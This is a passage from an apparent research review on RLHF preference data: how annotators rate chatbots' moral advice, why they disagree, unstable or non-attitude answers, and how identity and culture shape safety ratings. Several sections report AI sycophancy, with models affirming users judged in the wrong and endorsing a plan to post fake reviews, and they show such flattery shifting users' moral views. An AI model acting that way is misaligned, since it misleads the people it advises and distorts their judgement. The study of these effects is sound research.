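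An older comparison with the same column, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), tried to remove the difference in style. It used 20 of Appiah's published answers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, showed GPT-4 an example of his writing so that its advice would sound similar. Ethics experts, business students and online participants found the two sets of advice equally useful on average. This doesn't establish that GPT's advantage disappears once the styles match, because the study used an older model, asked about usefulness rather than morality, and had fewer than 200 raters, who might have missed a slight advantage.

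People may also agree with a model's verdicts. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, showed 153 participants answers to moral dilemmas written by people and by two older GPT-3.5 models. In the most emotionally difficult cases, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, participants agreed more with the newer of the two models than with the human answers. That model was less willing than people to sacrifice someone in such cases, and participants tended to disagree with cost-benefit arguments. Agreement with the yes-or-no verdict made up half of the researchers' measure, so the substance of the answers could explain a good part of the preference.

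In this experiment, length, typing mistakes and words such as "I" influenced whether participants thought a person had written an answer. Participants agreed more with answers they attributed to people, whoever had actually written them, but the style features didn't predict agreement directly. A typo can therefore make a moral argument more acceptable by making it seem human-written. This effect matters less for most preference datasets, because annotators usually know that both responses come from a machine.

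None of these studies gave people the same verdict and reasons in two different styles, so they don't show how much of the higher moral rating is a halo effect. To test this, an editor could rewrite Appiah's answers in GPT-4o's style and GPT-4o's in Appiah's, and separate groups could rate all four versions. If the ratings followed the style rather than the advice, the halo explanation would be much stronger.

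High ratings are also poor evidence that the advice is sound. Scientific American quotes an early version of Dillion's paper as claiming that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", but ratings can only show that the models seem expert to the raters. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports on a study in which language models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes" to moral dilemmas, even when two versions of a question were logically identical. A rater who sees a thoughtful answer to only one version cannot detect this bias.

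### Whether people reward agreement

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, mixes taste with morality more thoroughly than formatting does, because a reply that praises someone's conduct is pleasant to read and also contains a moral judgement. A common explanation for sycophantic chatbots is that annotators prefer replies that agree with them, and models learn this preference in training.

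The early evidence for this came from HH-RLHF, whose responses Sharma and colleagues (2023) labelled for various features. They found that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising Anthropic's Claude 2 more strongly against a model of people's preferences increased some forms of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) describe these results in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and argue that researchers doing such studies need to check whether the user was right. For example, a chatbot isn't flattering a user by agreeing that the Earth orbits the Sun.

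They took up to 50,000 examples each from LMArena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, and kept the 41,783 interactions in which the user made a claim. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, classified each claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on. It then scored each response from 0, for strongly challenging the user, to 6, for explicitly endorsing what they had said. In tests on 398 other examples, a version of this grader matched human judgements about inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time.

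The researchers measured the preference for agreement as the share of pairs in which the more agreeable response won minus the share in which the less agreeable one won. In HH-RLHF, for example, these shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The two responses were equally agreeable in the remaining pairs.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
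| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

*Gap in percentage points; a positive number means that people tended to choose the more agreeable response.*

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That is reassuring about facts, but the two largest gaps they report for LMArena are for contested and invalid moral or interpersonal claims, so voters there seem to reward agreement most when it is least deserved. The figure of 23.4 is uncertain because the researchers required only 100 examples for each entry. With close to that minimum, the margin of error would be about 13 points in either direction, which would still leave a clear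 preference for agreement.

The grader labels a moral claim "invalid" when evidence refutes it, and puts claims that rest on values or faith in a separate category. The bottom row of the table therefore probably covers mistaken beliefs in moral settings, such as a user's unfair account of what a colleague did, rather than mistaken moral principles. The analysis comes closer to moral judgement than the experiment on factual errors does, but whether a claim is valid is still largely a factual question.

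One of the researchers' examples shows how the two overlap. A landlord ignored black mould for six months, and the user's daughter developed breathing problems. The user plans to open several accounts and destroy the landlord's online ratings. A sycophantic reply sympathises and treats the plan as ordinary reviewing. A better reply also sympathises, but distinguishes an honest review from a campaign of fake ones. Someone who votes for the first reply may like its warmth, want help with the plan, or think the landlord deserves the fake reviews.

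The three datasets differ partly because of how their makers collected them. LMArena's voters usually judge replies to their own messages, while Community Alignment invited annotators to think about values. Responses in Community Alignment also differed less in agreeableness, with 70% of pairs tied, compared with 52% in LMArena. Ties don't fully explain Community Alignment's small gap, because among pairs that didn't tie, the more agreeable response won about 52% of the time there and about 59% in LMArena and HH-RLHF. Three of the study's authors also helped to create Community Alignment, the dataset with the least sycophantic choices, but the pattern held with two other graders.

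Another possible explanation for the low HH-RLHF figure in the bottom row is that the sample includes both the helpful and harmless parts of the dataset. Willing replies tend to win in the helpful part and lose in the harmless part, so the two preferences would partly cancel.

If most users in a dataset are right about most things, annotators will often choose the reply that agrees with the user, and a reward model may learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the human choices to test it.

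The researchers also tested what happens when a language model does the judging. They asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for desirable values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user. The researchers then trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 pairs of grading criteria, one emphasising a value and the other its opposite. Models rewarded for the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those rewarded for its opposite. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

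The result is useful mainly because it shows how a request for a pleasant manner can become a request for agreement. A chatbot could be supportive by speaking gently to the tenant while telling them not to post fake reviews, but that reply would have scored lower under Claude's criteria.

### How approval changes users' moral judgements

The votes can't show whether people choose flattering replies despite knowing better or because the flattery has convinced them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied the second possibility in personal advice. They first gave language models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where the forum's users had decided against the writer. The models still affirmed the writer's conduct in 51% of cases on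 average.

Reddit users' verdicts are not moral facts, and *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cautions that their norms don't represent all cultures. It also warns that a model trained to resist users can start criticising people who did nothing wrong. The ELEPHANT benchmark includes a test that depends less on anyone's verdict. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes the test, which presents the same conflict from each side and checks whether the model tells both people that they were in the right. Sometimes neither person is at fault, but a model that regularly sides with both is probably responding to who is asking.

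Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such advice affects people. Participants received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic responses about a conflict. In the first experiment, which used hypothetical situations, sycophantic responses raised participants' ratings of how right they had been by 2.04 points. In the second, where participants talked live with a chatbot about a conflict, the increase was 1.04 points. Sycophantic responses also reduced participants' willingness to repair the relationship, by 1.45 points in the first experiment and 0.49 in the second.

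These results concern moral judgement directly, and because the researchers controlled which responses people received, they can attribute the change to the responses. The results don't isolate the effect of style, because the sycophantic replies also gave a more favourable verdict. People who ask for advice may reasonably change their minds when they get it, but approval from a chatbot that approves of nearly everyone gives them very little reason to do so.

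This affects preference data wherever the person who describes a quarrel also votes on the replies, as on LMArena. If a reply convinces a user that they were right to shout at their sister, the user may sincerely judge it more honest and more moral than the other reply. Telling voters to ignore flattery wouldn't help much, because they would no longer see it as flattery. Developers could roughly gauge the problem by showing the same exchanges to people who weren't involved, including somebody asked to take the sister's side, and comparing their choices with the user's.

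## Why annotators disagree, and when an answer is not a preference

If an outsider and a user choose different replies to the same question about a quarrel, they may disagree about right and wrong, or one may want a shorter answer, or one may have had no view and clicked on something to finish the task. Until recently, researchers could not tell these reasons apart in most public preference datasets, because the makers asked only one annotator about each pair or merged several annotators' choices into one label.

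In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained individual annotators' answers from two datasets to look for the causes of disagreement. (A different Zhang team built Community Alignment.) In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the gap between a person's two scores as a preference. They counted a pair as contested if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

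### Ten sources of disagreement

The researchers sorted the causes into ten categories, which fall into four classes.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The responses answer different readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
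| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, made-up facts and garbled text | 14% | 24% |

*Share of contested pairs. A pair can have more than one source.*

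Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators comes from differing preferences rather than mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite the study in arguing that developers should preserve variation in preferences as an end in itself. They distinguish it from errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, but admit that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

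The percentages are approximate. The researchers developed the categories from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each, with moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). With samples this small, a share of 20% could easily be off by eight points or more. The coders also had to infer the causes of disagreement from the texts.

"Response style" covers more than taste. In one MultiPref prompt, a user who has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" asks what it means. One response brings in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other keeps to the basic idea. An annotator who prefers the simpler response may be judging which one this user could follow, and that is a question of helpfulness.

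How much annotators disagree about refusals depends heavily on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which probably explains much of the difference from HelpSteer2, where the coders found no disagreements about safety. A dataset can therefore show little moral disagreement because its prompts don't provoke it.

### Splits over layout and splits over refusal

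A HelpSteer2 user asked how Chongqing and Chengdu hot pots differ. One response used a numbered list and the other used headings. If two annotators disagree about which format is better, a chatbot that learns who likes headings can satisfy both, and neither has reason to mind what the other gets.

A MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said that physical discipline wasn't acceptable, and the other suggested methods. An annotator who chooses the first response may well think that the chatbot shouldn't give the second to anybody, since the animal suffers whoever is asking. Giving each user the answer they would vote for decides this disagreement in favour of the people who wanted the methods.

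Many disagreements over refusals are less clearly moral, though. In MultiPref, the coders found four times as many disagreements where both responses refused as where only one did. One user asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologised and said that they aren't privileged. Annotators might agree that the chatbot should challenge the question and still differ over which correction is more accurate or less preachy.

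### What reward models learn from contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, then used 500 new examples to test whether the models were less confident about pairs that people disagreed on.

| Pairs in MultiPref | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% |
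| Contested | 80% | 66% |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% |

*Average probability that the reward model gave to the response it scored higher.*

The models were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. In HelpSteer2, after training on majority labels, their confidence was 72% on contested pairs and 75% on agreed ones. Training on every label should have lowered their confidence on contested pairs, because when four annotators split evenly, the Bradley-Terry penalty is lowest at a probability of 50%. But it lowered their confidence on all pairs, including those on which people agreed.

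As a remedy, the researchers replaced each response's single score with a bell curve that has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The gap between two responses then also follows a bell curve:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

Here ρ measures how closely the two scores rise and fall together. The researchers estimated it from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and a larger gap counts as a preference. Suppose A's mean is one point higher than B's and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.5, only about 2% of annotators should prefer B. If both are 2, about 30% should, a difference that a single score can't express.

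The new models predicted people's choices about as well as the old ones and were somewhat better at recognising contested pairs. Given one strongly contested pair from MultiPref and one other pair, the new model picked out the contested one 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which was slightly worse than guessing. But you can't tell from a large σ why people disagree, because a pair that divides annotators over headings could have the same σ as one that divides them over hitting a dog.

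Language models used as judges also tend to name a winner even when annotators disagree. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested did so in 73.8% of MultiPref's contested pairs, compared with 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed. On contested pairs with prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, it chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses were refusals, it usually preferred one that criticised the user's request or values to one that didn't. These results are compatible with Pasch's finding that such judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than users do, because a judge can do that and still prefer a response that complies.

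### Answers without a settled preference

All of this assumes that each annotator had a preference to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine people's answers. They draw on decades of research into surveys and decisions to describe several ways an answer can mislead.

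A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their own earlier answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator who has to score "Hi there! How can I help you today?" out of 100 may also have no opinion.

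People also construct preferences on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind. They choose differently when told a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, although the odds are the same. Ghafouri and colleagues accept some of these answers. If someone would choose A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. It is harder to justify training on a choice that depended on which response came first.

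Finally, annotators may read the same word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and another easy to act on. Each may answer consistently, so asking them again won't expose the problem. Researchers would have to interview them, or test statistically whether particular questions work differently for different groups. A developer might adapt a chatbot to users who disagree about values, but should rewrite a question that annotators understand differently.

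A single answer from each person is not enough to distinguish these cases from a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend asking again later, changing the wording, and reversing the order of the responses.

### The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms

Few datasets contain repeated questions, so the researchers looked for similar items that the same person had scored. Annotators scored chatbot responses in PRISM, but PluriHarms contains only prompts. To create *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 5,692 prompts at eleven levels of harm, then selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range. They asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of every prompt from 0 to 100 according to their own values. As reference points, the participants saw a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and one about trafficking children across borders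 at 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent in 56.4% of similar pairs and the median PluriHarms annotator in 36.7%. One person in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

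The researchers then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had scored identical responses from the same model inconsistently. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. For example, someone scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Four were measurement failures, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. Only one case looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The annotator gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot's agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

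Inconsistency also seemed to affect the verdicts. The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### How well the figures hold up

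The 56.4% probably includes many ordinary preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues report one set of 683 similar pairs in PRISM, 19.9% of them inconsistent, and another of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% inconsistent. The median seems to come from the larger set. The researchers matched items by prompt, and PRISM's annotators scored several models' answers to the same prompt, so someone who gave a good answer 80 and a poor one 40 could count as inconsistent. Even in the smaller set, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses.

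The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It rests on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. For instance, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and its partner asks for days of abuse, with injuries. An annotator who scores the second 20 points higher is paying attention, but the gap still counts towards the total. By the researchers' later classification, about 106 of the 240 large gaps went in the direction they expected.

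The three pairs that they considered equivalent provide better evidence. Annotators scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. They scored the first reactor prompt 14.9 points higher than the second on average, perhaps because ignoring alarms sounds more reckless, so that pair may not be equivalent. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app are a fairer test. Their average scores were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22.2% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. This is good evidence that surface wording can change individual harm ratings substantially.

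We can learn little about moral judgement from the 44 classified cases. Only four involved contested values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. Eighteen involved greetings, thanks and other pleasantries. The researchers classified all of these as non-attitudes, which isn't surprising because they used the type of content to help decide the category. A single annotator may also account for three of the 44 cases, because three scores for one greeting make three pairs. Since the researchers selected only inconsistent answers, as they acknowledge, they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are.

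The correlation with harm ratings depends on an unusual measure of inconsistency. For each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that person's scores}}$$

Someone who rates everything near 100 can't vary much, so high ratings might automatically look consistent. Dividing by the person's own baseline variance removes part of this effect, because a narrow range of scores makes both variances small.

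More seriously, the measure compares scores for different prompts, which Li and colleagues had deliberately made more or less harmful. Suppose Marta gives 95 to every prompt about self-harm and 5 to every prompt about banking. Her inconsistency for self-harm is zero. Imran gives 15 to a self-harm prompt from someone who wants to know the risks in order to avoid them, and 90 to one from someone who wants a method. His inconsistency is much higher, even if he would give the same scores next week. Marta will also have the higher average if the dataset contains many sensitive themes. So the correlation could arise because some people condemn whole subjects while others judge each request separately, even if everyone's views are stable.

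The effects on the verdicts are smaller than they appear from the headline figures. The 13.2-point gap is between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. For the majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly sampled five annotators per prompt. Sampling only from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and sampling only from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.7% is probably the sum of the two. Splitting the annotators at random would also change some borderline verdicts, but the researchers didn't report that comparison.

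Li and colleagues' results suggest that much of the disagreement in PluriHarms reflects consistent differences between annotators. They showed GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of another 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. If most answers were arbitrary, a person's earlier ratings would hardly help predict the rest. Part of the improvement may come from learning whether a person scores everything high or low, which needn't reflect a moral view.

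### Noise models and inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the different failures need different treatment. They say a developer should discard an answer that contains no information, but can learn something from one that holds only under a particular wording. Some researchers would say that better statistics can deal with all these failures, for example through a reward model that includes a separate noise level for each annotator and gives less weight to erratic ones. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but say that standard noise models assume errors in both directions, whereas inconsistent annotators lean towards lower harm ratings.

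The first reply is convincing, partly because even a sophisticated model cannot identify unstable answers without repeated questions. The second relies on the correlation of −0.65, so it is only as strong as that measure.

A simpler objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention. The researchers respond that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear cases consistently. But they give no figures for the attention checks, and attention could also vary with content. People probably read a greeting less carefully than an argument about slavery. Inattention would explain the three scores for "Hello" at least as well as a non-attitude does, though it is a less natural explanation for the Kanye West scores.

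### When a disagreement counts as moral

In the vaping example, Marta and an annotator who objects to reading the child's messages would choose different responses. A developer who sees only the two clicks would need to check several things before treating this as the moral disagreement it appears to be.

The developer could check whether the answers are stable by showing both annotators the pair again a week or two later, with the responses in the opposite order. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. That would be under a tenth of the average workload in MultiPref, but a fifth or more in HelpSteer2, where each person labelled about 75 examples on average.

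The annotators also need to have answered the same question. Marta may have judged which response a parent should follow, while the other annotator judged which one a company should let its chatbot give. If asked each question separately, they might agree on both.

The developer also has to rule out style as the reason they disagree, and could do so by swapping the two layouts to see whether either annotator switches. Usefulness is another possible reason to rule out. An annotator whose only objection to secret searches is that they would backfire might drop it after seeing evidence that they don't, without changing any moral view.

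Stability is the easiest of these conditions to test and the easiest to misread. Ruth will probably still dislike long paragraphs next month, but her dislike still won't be a moral judgement. Someone who wavers over whether it is acceptable for a parent to read a child's messages may be taking the moral question more seriously than someone who answers at once. If the first person's answer changes, the developer shouldn't record a settled verdict or conclude that the person has no moral view.

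## Identity, politics and moral outlook in safety ratings

If the two annotators who disagree about reading a teenager's messages pass all of these checks, their disagreement is a real moral one, and the developer would want to know who tends to be on each side. If that depends on politics or country, the choice of annotators will partly determine what the model learns.

Researchers have mostly studied this question with safety ratings, in which people judge how toxic or harmful a single post, conversation or image is. Choosing between two responses is a different task, so the results apply to preference datasets only indirectly.

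### Beliefs about racism and free speech

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 American crowdworkers how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts were anti-Black (one said "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"), five used African American English, and five contained swear words that didn't refer to any group. The crowdworkers also answered questions about their beliefs.

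| Annotator's belief or politics | Correlation with rating the anti-Black posts as racist |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Hate speech harms its targets | +0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| People should respect tradition | −0.24 |
| There is one correct way to use English | −0.17 |

Participants' racist beliefs alone account for about a third of the variation between people in these ratings. Their race mattered much less. Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

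The strongest correlation is partly circular. The scale for racist beliefs includes denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. Someone who agrees with that post is unlikely to call it racist, so the questionnaire and the rating partly measure the same opinion. Even so, the labels a developer collects depend on the opinions of the people who rate the posts.

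Sap and colleagues then had six people rate each of 571 posts, drawing on 173 participants in all, which is closer to how developers collect toxicity labels. They used a mixed effects model, which gives each participant a separate baseline before estimating the influence of beliefs. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist (coefficient −0.185), but politics was no longer significantly associated with these ratings. This study measured beliefs more crudely, with one question per scale.

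Beliefs predicted reactions to the other posts less well. In the larger group, racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with calling African American English racist, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, though conservatives in the second study rated such posts as more racist and more offensive. Respect for tradition had a correlation of 0.25 with objections to swearing, compared with 0.11 for belief in correct English. Both correlations are weak, but the difference suggests that people who object to swearing may be defending a social norm more than a standard of grammar.

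A model can inherit one group's view. For anti-Black posts, scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings given by people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings given by people low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this analysis a pilot.

### Demographic groups and chatbot safety

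In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) apply the same kind of question to chatbots. For the smaller part of the dataset, they hired 123 Americans to each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They dropped 19 participants for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five.

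Participants answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and policy breaches, and a "yes" to any of them marked the conversation as unsafe. One of the policies concerned promoting brands and celebrities. An "unsafe" label can therefore reflect a moral objection, a factual correction or a breach of a commercial rule.

The ethnic group with the most internal agreement depended on the measure used. Latine participants scored highest on a measure of reliability, while white participants had the largest majorities for the most popular answer. These results are compatible because reliability measures usually discount agreement expected by chance. A group that calls nearly every conversation safe will have large majorities but low reliability if its members disagree about which few are unsafe.

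In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,340 conversations rated by people in the US and India. They compared seven Bayesian multilevel models, which separate the influence of the annotator, the conversation and the annotator's group. They found that ethnicity, gender and age interact, so the difference between women's and men's ratings, for example, may vary by ethnicity. The effects of these characteristics also depended on how harmful the conversation was.

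The combined groups are small, however. Dividing the 104 Americans by five ethnicities, three generations and two genders leaves an average of three or four people in each group. Having each person rate more conversations shows their individual habits more clearly, but doesn't make a group of three more representative of, for example, young Latina women.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which about 630 people rated the harmfulness of about 1,000 AI-generated images from 0 to 4. The participants came in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The dataset appears to be an early version of DIVE.

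A randomly chosen woman's rating would be higher than a randomly chosen man's about 55% of the time, where 50% means no difference. The figure was 57% for Black participants compared with white participants, and 50.3% for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. These gaps are real but small, so a person's gender or ethnicity is a weak predictor of any one of their ratings.

Participants had rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ratings from what seems to be the same group of people, so its results aren't independent confirmation.

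| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

*Mean ratings from 0 to 4. Some differences don't match the columns exactly because of rounding.*

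The demographic gaps are smaller when people rate an image's harm to others rather than to themselves. Women rated harm to themselves 0.21 points higher than men did, but harm to others only 0.08 points higher. The gap between Black and white participants fell from 0.39 to 0.19. Much of the difference between groups therefore seems to come from how strongly people themselves react to an image.

Neither question quite asks for a moral judgement. Someone can predict that others will take offence and still think the offence unjustified. Rastogi and colleagues describe the question about harm to others as asking how harmful "any other people" would find the image, so participants may have pictured the most sensitive viewer they could think of. This may be why every group gave higher scores for harm to others.

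The contrast between women's and men's ratings hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed 350 images about sex or gender, so the many images that showed women in sexual or stereotyped ways don't fully explain women's higher ratings. Removing 200 images about race and nationality made just as little difference to the contrast between white and other participants. Seeing people like themselves is therefore not the only reason these groups are more sensitive.

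The researchers used GPT-4o to analyse the written comments, and it labelled 24.4% of them as expressing some moral sentiment. Comments that expressed concern for care, equality or purity (avoiding what seems degrading or contaminating) tended to accompany higher harm ratings. But participants wrote the comments to explain their ratings, so the moral language doesn't predict those ratings in the way a separate questionnaire could. A third of participants wrote no comments.

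Some comments mixed taste with harm. Participants called badly drawn faces "disturbing", and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Another wrote that an image was harmless and the man's face merely distorted. A better image generator would have changed some of the harm ratings even if the participants' moral views had stayed the same.

### Regions and moral foundations

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) measured moral outlook directly, using a 36-statement questionnaire about moral foundations. It scored 4,309 people from 21 countries on care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. Each participant also rated how offensive 40 English social media comments were on a five-point scale.

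The researchers grouped participants by region and, separately, by moral profile. For each group, they divided the agreement among members by the members' agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

| How the researchers grouped people | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Eight regions | 1.00 (East Asian countries they call the Sinosphere) | 1.36 (sub-Saharan Africa) |
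| Six moral profiles | 0.75 | 1.46 |

The most and least united groups were both moral profiles, but most of the other profiles had ratios close to 1. Davani and colleagues conclude that regions are generally more distinct in their perspectives than moral profiles. Agreement was low under both groupings, with reliability within a group never above 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The moral profiles may also reflect people's habits in answering questionnaires. People in one profile agreed strongly with statements about all six moral foundations, and most of them came from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. They may care more about all six foundations, or they may be more willing to agree with survey statements in general.

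In the rating task, North Americans also chose "I don't understand this message" for about 6% of comments, compared with about 2% for people from sub-Saharan Africa. The comments were in English and many concerned American life, so it seems unlikely that the North Americans understood less. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, or more aware that a comment could have a second meaning.

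Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tested whether culture adds anything to age, gender and ethnicity. They searched for safety datasets that record both demographics and some geographic background, and found only eight. For ratings on a scale, their starting model is

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

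where *H* is the harm rating that person *i* gives item *j*, *u* is how severe the person is in general, *v* is how harmful the item seems in general, and ε is whatever remains. They then added demographic groups, cultural zones, or both. If groups explain why some people are more severe than others, adding them should reduce the unexplained variation in *u*.

| Dataset | Demographics alone | Cultural zone alone | Zone added to demographics |
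|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% | No improvement |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| DICES (larger part) | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| D3CODE | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

*Reduction in unexplained variation between annotators.*

Adding cultural zone to demographics significantly improved predictions in six of the eight datasets, but not in DIVE (p = 0.581). D3CODE's low demographic figure may be due to its lack of ethnicity data.

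The PRISM result is especially hard to interpret. Its participants rated their own conversations with chatbots, so no two people rated the same one. If people in different countries raise different subjects, the chatbots may give some of them more harmful answers, and this could appear in the model as a difference in values.

Saakyan and colleagues also assigned "culture" by country. They preferred the country where someone was born or had lived longest, but half of the datasets record only nationality or where people live now. They then placed each country in a cultural zone based on national averages from the World Values Survey. A secular Egyptian and a devout one are therefore in the same zone, even if they disagree about every item.

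### Equal averages with different verdicts

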